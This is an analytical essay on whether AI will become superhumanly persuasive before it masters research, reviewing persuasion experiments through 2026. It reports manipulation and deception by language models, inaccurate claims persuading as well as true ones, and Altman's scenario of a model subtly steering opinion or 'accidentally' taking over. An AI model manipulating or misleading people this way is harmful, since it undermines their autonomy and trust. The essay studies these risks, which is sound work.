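# Whether AI will out-persuade humans before it out-researches them

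## What the claim says and what would count as superhuman

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to surpass people at persuasion and at research, including the research that produces better AI. People who study AI disagree about which will happen first. Much of the disagreement goes back to a prediction by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. On 24 October 2023 (25 October in Britain), he wrote on X that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post with its time stamp.

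Altman did not explain what he meant by superhuman, and commentators interpreted it differently. *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023), published by Fox News nine days later, reported several of their views. Phil Siegel, founder of the Center for Advanced Preparedness and Threat Response Simulation, thought that some AI technology was "already at that point". Aiden Buzzetti, president of the Bull Moose Project, expected AI to do no more than a rhetorically gifted person can, and saw "nothing superhuman about it". Christopher Alexander, an analyst at Pioneer Development Group, compared AI with social media, which he thought was hard to outperform.

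*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the days of GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, had already put numbers on the idea. It calls an AI "highly competent" at persuasion if a person who knows it may be lying, and who talks to it for as long as he likes, has an even chance of coming away trusting it above his other sources for the next few days. The essay gives a 15% chance that about $100 million of dedicated effort could produce such a system at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. It gives 30% to a companion program with the influence of a charismatic, opinionated partner, and 30% to an assistant that people come to trust over their friends. It calls these figures "very made-up", but they make it less likely than not that persuasion would arrive well before general planning ability, whereas Altman, about two years later, expected that it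 would.

Altman returned to the subject with a different emphasis at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025. He listed three frightening kinds of AI scenario: someone misuses a powerful system, a system escapes control, or society comes to depend on systems it cannot understand. In the last case, he thought society could veer off course "even without a drop of malevolence from anyone" (The Washington Times, 2025). Digital Trends quotes him describing this as a case where the models "kind of accidentally take over the world".

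That October, Altman described how this might work to the economist Tyler Cowen in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). In his scenario, the whole world talks to one model, the model keeps learning from the world, and at some point "it just subtly convinces you of something", without anyone having intended it. Cowen was doubtful, saying that as a professor he finds people hard to persuade. Altman replied that he hoped Cowen was right.

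The 2023 post was about AI's skill at persuasion, while the worry about an accidental takeover is about its reach. Altman told Cowen that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and a model no more eloquent than a decent newspaper columnist could move opinion if it leaned the same way in every one of those conversations. So the later worry could come true without any AI becoming superhuman at persuasion. Cowen's classroom experience is fair evidence that one speaker seldom converts a listener, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a slight push on everybody at once.

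In early 2025 the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said he thought he agreed with the original claim, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*. He concluded that if persuasion comes first, whoever makes a widely used model can build in persuasion towards their own ideals before anything like general intelligence exists. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, the other guest, made a narrower point, about holding attention rather than changing minds. He saw no reason why developers could not, within some years, train a language model to maximise the time people spend in a chat app.

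In May 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced that "Superpersuasion is here" in issue 414 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. The experiment behind the headline tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. 1,242 Americans took a quiz of trivia and forecasting questions. Some worked alone, and others exchanged text messages with a persuader, who was either a person or the model. The experimenters paid bonuses to quiz takers for accuracy and to human persuaders for steering people to an assigned answer. Claude often did better than the human persuaders, both at leading people to right answers and at leading them to wrong ones. But Clark noted that quiz takers paired with the model yielded less as the experiment went on. The human persuaders were motivated, but they didn't have to be professionals. "Superpersuasion" in this headline therefore means beating a motivated member of the public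 at influencing quiz answers, a much weaker claim than most readers would take from the word.

### Persuasion against general intelligence, and against research

Altman compared persuasion with general intelligence, meaning ability across the whole range of intellectual work, not with skill at research. An AI with superhuman general intelligence is also superhuman at research, since research is part of that range. But an AI could automate research while remaining worse than people at much else.

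Suppose AI automates research some years before it reaches superhuman general intelligence. Altman's claim would be true whether superhuman persuasion arrived before automated research or in the years between automated research and general intelligence. His claim is therefore weaker than the claim that persuasion comes before research, and evidence for his claim does not by itself establish the stronger one.

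The word "well" narrows the gap between the two claims, though. Researchers have long discussed a feedback loop in which AI does AI research and so produces better AI, which does the research faster. If that loop runs quickly, general intelligence follows automated research within months, which leaves hardly any time for persuasion to arrive after research and still come "well before" general intelligence. Altman's prediction is then very nearly a prediction that persuasion beats research. If the loop is slow, the two predictions stay separate. Altman mentioned the loop in the interview with Cowen, calling it "well understood" and much discussed, but he was talking about chips and robots and did not rank it against persuasion.

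### How models learn, and the case for research first

The simplest opposing view is that machines first master skills with checkable answers. This view comes from how developers train language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Training begins with text prediction. At each point in an enormous collection of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. If it gave the actual next fragment a probability of *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts, computer code, and the patterns of sermons, sales letters and closing speeches, because all of these help to predict text.

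A model trained only to predict text needs further training to become a useful assistant. In the next stage, people compare alternative answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model on these judgments to estimate which answers people would like, and use its estimates to score the first model's answers. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to make the first model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored well.

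For some tasks, a program, rather than people or a model of their tastes, can compute the score. It can run code against tests or compare the answer to a mathematical problem with the known solution. Such a score is called a verifiable reward. A program can mark millions of attempts cheaply, and flattery doesn't affect its scores, so one would expect AI to improve fastest at mathematics and programming. Much of AI research consists of writing programs and measuring the results. Persuasion has no verifiable reward because no program can check whether a stranger has really changed her mind.

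As stated, this view is compatible with Altman's prediction. AI could prove theorems better than any mathematician before it can out-argue a good lawyer, and he could still be right, since proving theorems is a small part of general intelligence. The view does contradict the claim that superhuman persuasion will arrive before superhuman research, at least for research tasks that a program can mark. It doesn't extend to choosing which question to study, because that, like persuasion, has no answer key.

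### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

From here on, persuasion means changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. It includes manipulation and deception only where those words appear. Writers on AI distinguish these three terms in different ways, and some disputes about how persuasive a system is are actually disputes about definitions.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use persuasion as an umbrella term for influence that a person could at least in theory resist. It excludes coercion, which works by threats or other incentives too strong to refuse. The term covers rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage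 a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs, but people can also be manipulated without being deceived, for example when someone works on their emotions until they give in. Rational persuasion can also do harm. For example, good arguments may convince someone to feed a child a nutritious meal when neither party knows the child is allergic to it.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that reason and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence for exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. Counting how many people change their minds does not distinguish the two. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues separately from how far people's beliefs and behaviour moved.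 Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the movement, so the number of minds a model changes is not a reliable measure of how manipulative it is.

Intent is another difficulty in defining manipulation. One definition that El-Sayed and colleagues quote makes manipulation something a person does "intentionally and covertly", and philosophers dispute whether a language model intends anything. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a way to define deception without intent, by counting every case in which a system's outputs are false or lead to false beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly define manipulative outputs by how they are likely to work on the reader. In Altman's accidental scenario, a model drifts into playing on people's biases without anyone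 having aimed for that, which would count as manipulation under a definition based on effects but not under one based on intent.

### How high to set the bar

To call a persuader superhuman one has to say which humans it surpasses, and at what. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a post for the research organisation Forethought, sorts persuasive ability into four tiers:

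- The median human.
- The median professional at his own work, such as a salesman making sales or a diplomat negotiating.
- The human peak, with Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy and Bill Clinton at political conversation in person as examples.
- The genuinely superhuman, which is meaningfully better than those people in several important respects.

Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, founding ideologies and, explicitly, deception. By that definition, Linch places current AI systems somewhere between the median human and the median professional, but accepts that they beat professional canvassers and expert debaters in single conversations in experiments published in 2026.

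*Levels of superpersuasion*, an essay on an online forum, offers a scale that goes higher, from subhuman through the ordinary human, the charismatic leader and a "hypnotic" level to arbitrary control, where the right sounds could make a listener pick up an axe and swing it. Its author would be surprised if AI could go beyond charismatic persuasion tailored to each of a great many people at once, because the channel is so narrow. A chess program far better than any human still loses to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces, and a persuader limited to a few hundred words may be in the same position. I think this is a reasonable ground for doubting the top of the scale, but Altman's claim does not require AI to get there. An AI can exceed the best human persuaders and still be unable to make people do things they are firmly set against.

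Two bars for each skill are enough to compare persuasion with research. An AI passes the conversational bar when it beats expert human persuaders in a single text conversation. It passes the broad persuasion bar, which is close to Linch's top tier, when it clearly exceeds the best human persuaders at lasting influence in the world. An AI passes the research task bar when it beats skilled researchers at well-defined tasks with a checkable result, such as making a training program run faster without loss of accuracy. It passes the full research bar when it exceeds the best human AI researchers at the whole job, including choosing what to study. Pairing each persuasion bar with each research bar gives four possible races.

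| | Task bar (well-defined research tasks) | Full research bar (the whole job) |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversational bar** (one text conversation) | Can AI beat expert persuaders in a conversation before it beats skilled researchers at set tasks? Experiments can test both sides. | Can AI beat expert persuaders in a conversation before it outdoes the best researchers at everything they do? This race favours persuasion most. |
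| **Broad bar** (lasting influence in the world) | Can AI surpass the great persuaders of the age before it beats skilled researchers at set tasks? This race favours research most. | Can AI surpass the great persuaders before it outdoes the best researchers? Neither side has a simple test. |

A persuasion-first order means that AI passes the stated persuasion bar before the stated research bar, and a research-first order means the opposite. If AI passes the lower bar for each skill before the higher one, it can pass the four bars in six sequences. Persuasion wins all four races in the sequence where AI passes both persuasion bars first, and research wins all four where AI passes both research bars first. In the other four sequences, persuasion wins the race between its lower bar and the higher research bar (top right), while research wins the race between its lower bar and the higher persuasion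 bar (bottom left). In those sequences, two people who each have a different one of these two races in mind will give opposite answers and both be right.

The assumption about lower and higher bars is safer for research than for persuasion. A researcher's job includes the well-defined tasks, so an AI that excels at the whole job can presumably do them. But lasting influence doesn't require the ability to out-persuade people in a single conversation. A companion program might gain great influence over its users through months of daily contact without being able to beat a professional at persuading a stranger in ten minutes. The same is true of the model in Altman's accidental scenario.

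Several of the disagreements above look smaller once each claim is placed in the table. Clark's announcement rests on a contest with motivated members of the public, which is easier than anything in the top row. Linch's more sober verdict belongs in the bottom row, so the two would be compatible even if they had not been written about sixteen months apart. The view that checkable skills come first is strongest in the left-hand column, where a program can mark the research. Altman's prediction lies beyond the right-hand column, because general intelligence is a higher bar than research alone, and he never said which row he meant. The disagreements that better definitions cannot remove are in the top-left and bottom-right cells, where the bars for persuasion and research are similar.

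## AI against expert human persuaders in experiments

Up to 2025, experiments comparing language models with human persuaders mostly found them about equally persuasive. In a much larger set of experiments in 2026, AI clearly outperformed humans, even professionals. The earlier results help interpret the later ones because the outcome depended heavily on who the human persuaders were and what the experimenters allowed each side to do.

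### The record up to 2025

In April 2024 Anthropic published a test of its Claude 3 models. People rated how much they agreed with a claim, read a short argument for it, and rated it again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the models, changed readers' ratings about as much as arguments by people did. The human writers were ordinary participants in an online study, and the readers could not reply to the arguments.

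*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports an experiment with 4,955 participants that compared messages written by GPT-4 with messages by human persuasion experts on issues that divide Americans. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the experts overall and more persuasive on some issues. The researchers also told GPT-4 to imitate the language and beliefs of a political party, but this made no significant difference to how persuasive its messages were.

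Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested short debates rather than single messages. Each of 900 participants debated online with a member of the public or with GPT-4. The topics varied in how strong people's opinions on them tend to be. Half of the opponents received sociodemographic facts about the participant. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than the human opponents in 64.4% of the comparisons that had a winner. That amounts to odds of 1.81 to 1, or about 81% better than even odds, which is the other figure Salvi and colleagues give. Open Forum's *ChatGPT me up* wrongly reported that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive". It also reported that without the personal facts, GPT-4 did no better or worse than the human opponents.

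Experienced debaters provided a stronger test of argument in *This House Debates AI*, in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 of them. Five raters read each debate without knowing who had written what, chose a winner and scored both sides on 11 aspects of quality. The model won 51.2% of its debates and came sixth of 21 on average score. The debates did not quite test persuasion, though, because the raters were judging performances and could choose a winner without changing their own minds.

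AI's clearest win of this period was by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the quiz experiment behind Jack Clark's "Superpersuasion" headline of May 2025. The researchers later added DeepSeek v3 and found that AI's advantage varied with the model and with whether the persuader argued for a right or a wrong answer. Unlike Claude, the human persuaders stayed about as persuasive over repeated interactions.

A 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies found language models and people about equally persuasive, which was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. But the result averages over several models and several kinds of human opponent, so it does not show how the best model would do against the best people. Nobody had yet run a large live contest between current models and top human persuaders who had a strong reason to win.

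### How the 2026 experiments worked

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, run between October 2025 and May 2026. They involved 295 human persuaders, 6,923 people to be persuaded and 18,978 conversations. The AI models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, though not every experiment used every model. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data, which left them less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

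The first three experiments concerned British policy. The ten policies included keeping the monarchy, legalising physician-assisted suicide, raising the state pension age, and a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. Each policy statement also named a drawback, so persuaders could not rely on listeners failing to think of the obvious objection. For instance, the immigration statement was that Britain should allow more immigrants even if this strains public services. Participants answered three questions about how far they agreed with a policy, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was their starting score.

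A web application then paired the participant at random with an AI or a human persuader who was online. She did not know which she had. The two alternated messages for up to ten turns, and she could leave after the second turn. The typical conversation lasted seven turns and 14 minutes. Afterward, she answered the three questions again.

Some participants instead talked with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject. They served as a control group, because people may change their answers just from being asked twice or because a pleasant chat has put them in an agreeable mood. Persuasive impact is the shift in average agreement among people who talked with a persuader, minus the control group's shift. If the control group moved by 1 point and the people who talked with a persuader moved by 13, that persuader's impact would be 12 points.

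In practice Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the impact with a statistical model of this form:

*agreement after = a × agreement before + issue + type of partner + b × earlier conversations + persuader + participant + error*

The persuasive impact is the model's term for the type of partner, with the control group as the baseline. The other terms adjust for factors that could distort it. Some issues are easier to move people on than others. Participants could also come back for up to five sessions, each on a different issue, so the model adjusts for their previous conversations and for how easy they are to move in general. The persuader term adjusts for individual talent, so that one gifted debater does not make debaters as a group look strong.

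Hackenburg and colleagues recruited four groups of human persuaders and gave the more skilled ones strong incentives. The groups were random laypeople, laypeople who had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, elite debaters from world championship debating, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had a median of about 10,000 conversations behind them. The canvassers received the list of issues a week ahead, were paid £140 an hour and had a chance at the same prizes as the tournament winners. Preparation across the expert groups included choosing their own issues, researching in advance and practising live for hours, and bonuses reached £1,000.

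The models were prompted to supply information, the strategy that had worked best for changing attitudes in earlier experiments. In other tests, prompts of this kind have made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models substantially less persuasive. If the same happened here, the average for AI understates how persuasive the GPT models could have been with different instructions.

### The size of AI's lead

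AI beat every class.

| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary participants | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debating | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations (median) | 5.9 |

AI's lead of 5 points on a 100-point scale is large relative to the human experts' own effect. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points, and the models beat them by 5.9, for a total of 12.8 points, nearly double the canvassers' effect on the same issues. The 95% confidence interval for that lead ran from 4.3 to 7.5 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

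Uneven dropout is a more serious worry. In the first two experiments, participants talking with an AI were less likely to leave before giving their final answers than those talking with a person. If people who disliked being argued with left the human conversations early, that could bias the comparison in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore computed bounds on AI's lead under extreme assumptions about who was missing. In effect, one bound removes the most persuaded people from the AI group until both groups have lost equal shares. AI was still more persuasive. Overall dropout was also 5% or less in each experiment.

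These figures compare averages, and the average world championship debater is not the best persuader alive. They are strong evidence that AI has passed the conversational bar, but not that it has passed the broad one.

It is harder to say when AI passed the conversational bar. GPT-4o is the oldest of the six models, first released in May 2024. If it beat the elite debaters, AI may have reached this level about two years before Hackenburg and colleagues published. But the leads in the table are averages over several models, so stronger models could have raised the average even if GPT-4o lost. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, ranks the two Claude models highest and lists GPT-4o among the others, but gives no figures for any of them. OpenAI also kept updating GPT-4o after its release, so a win by the version tested would not prove that the original could have won. It is safest to date the crossing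 to the period of the experiments, though it may have happened earlier.

### Whether practice closed the gap

The debaters might have lost because the opponent was unfamiliar. They had spent years learning to beat other people in front of judges, but here they had to change a stranger's mind in a chat window. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 returning debaters a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and review their own past conversations, each marked with how much the other person's view had changed. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

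Clark reports that the debaters improved with coaching but that none of them did better than the AI, which led the coached group by 4.1 points in the first version of the results. So the AI's lead didn't come only from a technique that the debaters could copy once they had seen it. One round of coaching is a limited test of what people can learn, though. Strong Go players have improved over years of study with programs that beat them, and no persuader has yet had years of practice against an AI.

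### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment also constrained the AI, and this produced the most informative result of the four. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that AI's advantage came from its throughput, the amount of text it produces in a given time. In the constrained condition, the models had to write messages of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before replying, the averages for elite debaters in the first experiment.

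The delay was easy to impose, but the models did not keep reliably to a word count. Some overshot and others undershot. The researchers corrected each model's target daily with the formula

*new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)*

where *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned data already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words with 40% of the data in. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If it hits 45 for the remaining 60%, its overall average comes to 51. The match is therefore between averages, and individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

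With this handicap, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 in the first version of the results.

Participants' ratings of their partners suggest how the handicap affected the conversations. Ratings for the strength of the partner's arguments and for how much participants had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by 6.8 and 6.4 points. Participants also rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like, but this evidently did not make up for its having less to say.

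### The claim-density account

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute these results to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. An automated system extracted these claims from every message and checked them by searching the web. Unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, while constrained AI made about 12.

Across the groups of persuaders, average persuasive impact rose with the logarithm of average claim density, so each doubling of density went with roughly the same gain in impact. This relationship accounted for 89% of the variation in impact among all groups, 89% among the human groups alone and 90% among the AI variants alone. The pattern therefore doesn't simply reflect a gap between AI and humans, because human groups with higher claim density also persuaded more.

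In a second test, Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed individual conversations, predicting each participant's final agreement from the logarithm of the number of claims and whether the partner was human or AI. If AI had another advantage, such as better phrasing or better judgment of its listener, the type of partner should still have affected agreement when the number of claims was equal. The remaining difference was 0.9 points with the constrained AI excluded and 1.4 points with it included. Neither was distinguishable from zero, but the confidence intervals extended to about 3 points, so a modest difference between humans and AI remains possible.

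As an illustration, suppose that impact is linear in the logarithm of the number of claims, and that the difference in impact between the unconstrained and the constrained AI was 4.2 points. Going from 12 claims to 37 is log₂(37/12) ≈ 1.62 doublings, so each doubling would add about 4.2/1.62 ≈ 2.6 points. This is not an estimate by Hackenburg and colleagues.

The gain from each additional claim shrinks quickly. Going from 12 claims to 24 adds 2.6 points, or about 0.2 points per claim. Going from 24 to 48 adds the same amount, or about 0.1 points per claim. By this arithmetic, a model that made 74 claims would gain only 2.6 points over one that made 37, even if the listener could take in that many. Making more claims is therefore unlikely, by itself, to turn a moderate lead over experts into the extreme forms of persuasion that some people fear.

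The figure of 2.6 probably overstates the effect of claims, because it attributes all 4.2 points to them. The handicap reduced the number of claims, but it also made messages shorter and replies slower, and people felt less understood. A long, immediate answer may seem knowledgeable or attentive regardless of the facts it contains.

The statistical tests have a similar weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the partner, but not the number of claims. A participant who is open to persuasion may stay longer and ask more questions, which prompts her partner to make more claims. Her openness would then explain part of the link between claims and persuasion. Group averages also tend to fit a line more closely than individual results do, so a figure of 89% for groups does not mean that claim density explains 89% of why one person changes her mind and another doesn't. A cleaner experiment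 would hold the length and speed of messages fixed and vary only the number of facts. Until someone runs one, the evidence that throughput as a whole drives persuasion is stronger than the evidence that facts are the part of it responsible.

### Whether the claims have to be true

Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

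This helps to explain an earlier result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and that supported the 2026 experiments. The institute had found that prompting a model for information or training it to persuade made it more persuasive and less accurate. It warned that this did not mean inaccurate claims were more persuasive. A model asked for ever more facts might use up the reliable ones and fall back on weaker material. The 2026 finding fits that explanation, because if false claims work about as well as true ones, a model that has run out of facts loses little persuasiveness by continuing without them.

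Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* relays the psychologist Tom Stafford's view that persuasion by facts is good news about human reasonableness. It is better news than if the AI had won by flattery or by exploiting people's fears. But people who respond equally to true and false claims are responding to what looks like evidence. This is reasonable when the speaker is honest, since few people can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, but it also allows a dishonest speaker to mislead them.

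### Donations

Changing an answer on a scale costs nothing, so Hackenburg and colleagues used real money in the fourth experiment. Earlier work gave reason to doubt that AI would do as well here, having found that a model's effect on attitudes can differ from its effect on behaviour, and that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from the firm AppcoUK asked for donations. The choice of charity favoured them, since the firm's team had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had consistently done best in the previous experiments. It was prompted to explain what a donation achieves, for example by giving concrete facts about what the charity can do with the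 money. The typical conversation took ten minutes.

AI raised more than the canvassers, by 14.7 percentage points of the bonus, or about 15 pence per participant, in the revised version of the results. In the first version, the lead was 10.8 points, with a confidence interval from 6.4 to 15.1, so the revised figure lies just inside the original range. Press reports and commentary from June 2026 rely on the first figure.

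The first version of the paper described AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the revised version as more than three times. In the first version, AI raised giving by 17.2 points over the control group and the canvassers raised it by 6.4, but the interval for the canvassers ran from 0.0 to 12.8. The ratio is less dependable than the difference, because dividing by a number that might be close to zero can produce almost any multiple. There is good evidence that AI raised more money than these canvassers, but "three times" is a rough description of one sample. The £1 stake is also very small, as Linch points out.

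In the first version's breakdown, the share of people who donated was 6.0 points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 points higher.

Participants also rated their partner on seven techniques that might lead someone to donate, including appeals to emotion, anticipated regret and getting the listener to plan when and how to act. AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its prompt had asked for only one of them. The widest gap, 15.0 points, was for getting people to form a plan. The model may have used a broad range of techniques without being told to. The scores could also reflect a halo effect, in which people who enjoyed a conversation, or had just given money because of it, rate everything about their partner highly. Because a halo effect would raise scores on every question, these ratings are weak evidence about how the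 AI persuaded people.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a slowed-down AI in the donation experiment, so volume could explain the AI's lead on policy questions while something else, such as better use of those techniques, explains part of its lead in fundraising.

### Does winning by volume count?

Some people will hesitate to call AI a superhuman persuader if it wins because it writes more. The handicapped AI only tied with the coached debaters and was no better than them word for word. Without the handicap, its lead came from competing in writing, which people produce slowly. A debater who writes 51 words in 92 seconds, including the time to read and think, produces about 33 words a minute. To make three times as many claims in the same style, she would have to produce about 100 words a minute, and few people can type that fast even when they already know what to say.

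A human persuader can easily speak faster than she can type, and in speech the listener's attention would limit the AI and the human equally. On this view, the experiments measured typing speed as much as persuasive skill, and the result could be different face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test persuasion by voice, by video or in person.

The opposing answer is that persuasion is measured by its results. Nobody discounts a calculator's arithmetic because it is fast, and no one who uses AI to persuade will make it wait 92 seconds before replying. Speed alone is also not enough to persuade people. Someone who could type 100 words a minute would still have to think of 37 relevant claims about whichever of ten policies came up, and fit them to what the other person had just written. Programs could produce text faster than people long before they could persuade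 anyone. GPT-4 already wrote quickly when Salvi and colleagues tested it, but without personal data it was only as persuasive as members of the public, although the structured format and time limit of those debates may have given it less chance to use its speed.

Both answers fit the evidence because they concern different abilities. The second is better for the conversational bar, which depends only on who wins a text conversation, and AI wins it. The first is right about skill at equal length and speed, where the evidence supports a tie. Tying with coached world championship debaters is remarkable for a machine, but it shows expert rather than superhuman skill. Where the channel limits how much anyone can say, as in a televised debate or a 30-second advertisement, AI would have to win with that skill alone.

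## Whether the persuasive advantage carries into everyday life

Participants in the 2026 experiments had agreed to talk with a stranger for about 15 minutes, and they reported their opinions immediately afterward. The broad bar requires lasting influence in the world, which depends on how much of the opinion change lasts and how many people would ever have such a conversation.

### What is left after several months

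In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone they had tried to persuade. From the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people, a little over two-thirds of the original number, rated the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Effect straight after, in points | Effect months later, in points | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
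| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The first column covers only the conversations that people re-rated, so it differs slightly from the results of the full experiments. AI kept about a seventh of its effect. The human persuaders' remaining effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

Some of the persuasive effect lasted most of a year, which suggests that participants had not only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. They would have had little reason to do so that much later. AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, even though its long, rapid messages leave a listener little time to think of objections, and opinions formed with little scrutiny tend not to last. Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered this follow-up in advance, which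 weakens the evidence somewhat, though they reused the statistical model from the main experiments. People who had talked with an AI were as likely to return for the follow-up as people who had talked with a human.

The effect on donations was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, for either the AI or the canvassers. Participants received a new £1 bonus at that point and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 1.4 percentage points more of the bonus than those who had talked with a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

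The fading of AI's effect matters less when a decision falls on a known date. If the effect shrank at a constant rate over ten months, it halved about every 3.6 months, and a voter who talked with the AI a month before an election would still be 10 or 11 points from where she started. Opinions probably slip back fastest in the first weeks, so the true figure is likely lower. Still, Linch cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. A campaign that wants one vote or one signature can hold its conversations shortly before the decision. Someone who wants to found a movement has to keep renewing the effect, and nobody yet knows whether a second or tenth conversation with the same person adds to the first, only restores its effect, or does less each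 time.

### From one conversation to a population

The effect on a whole population is a simple product:

*shift in the average = share of people reached × average shift per person reached*

If 10% of a population has a conversation with an AI like those in the experiments, average agreement immediately moves by 0.10 × 12.9, or about 1.3 points. Months later, 0.10 × 1.9, or about 0.2 points, of that shift remains. Human persuaders who reached the same 10% would move the average by about 0.7 points at first and 0.04 points months later.

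This estimate probably overstates AI's effect. It assumes that people who never volunteer for surveys respond to the AI like people who do, and that nobody argues the other side. If a rival campaign uses its own AI on the same voters, much of the shift in opinion may cancel out. But the estimate also leaves out the effect of people repeating the AI's arguments to their friends, which would raise the figure.

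Messages also differ far more in reach than in persuasiveness, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. A television advertisement that moves each viewer by 1 point and reaches 60% of voters would move the average across all voters by 0.6 points. An AI conversation four times as persuasive would have to reach 15% of voters to match it.

Real campaigns have fallen far short of that. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used AI agents to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a back-and-forth conversation with the agent. Even if those conversations worked as well as the ones in the experiments, average opinion among the people he texted would have moved by about 0.2 points, and that shift would have shrunk to 0.03 points after some months.

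### The sceptics

In the autumn of 2026 several writers argued that AI's success at persuasion in experiments had not carried over into everyday life. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. He argues that it is difficult to get someone's attention and to change a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuasion by language model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign but modest given that the technology makes the conversation itself almost free, because most of the money evidently goes on getting people to listen.

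Linch, with moderate uncertainty, puts AI below the median professional at persuasion. He gives less weight to AI's wins in experiments than to his overall impression that AI persuasion is rarer and less consequential in the world than one would expect if AI matched professionals. His impression is a reasonable guide to how much AI persuasion has achieved so far, but a poorer guide to how well AI would do if more people used it to persuade. Successful persuasion is also easy to miss, because people who have been persuaded usually think they made up their own minds.

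In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes the most detailed case that the advantage has not carried into everyday life. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can buy a superhuman persuader, the effects should be visible. He looked for them in elections, in covert influence operations and on social media, and found none.

#### Elections

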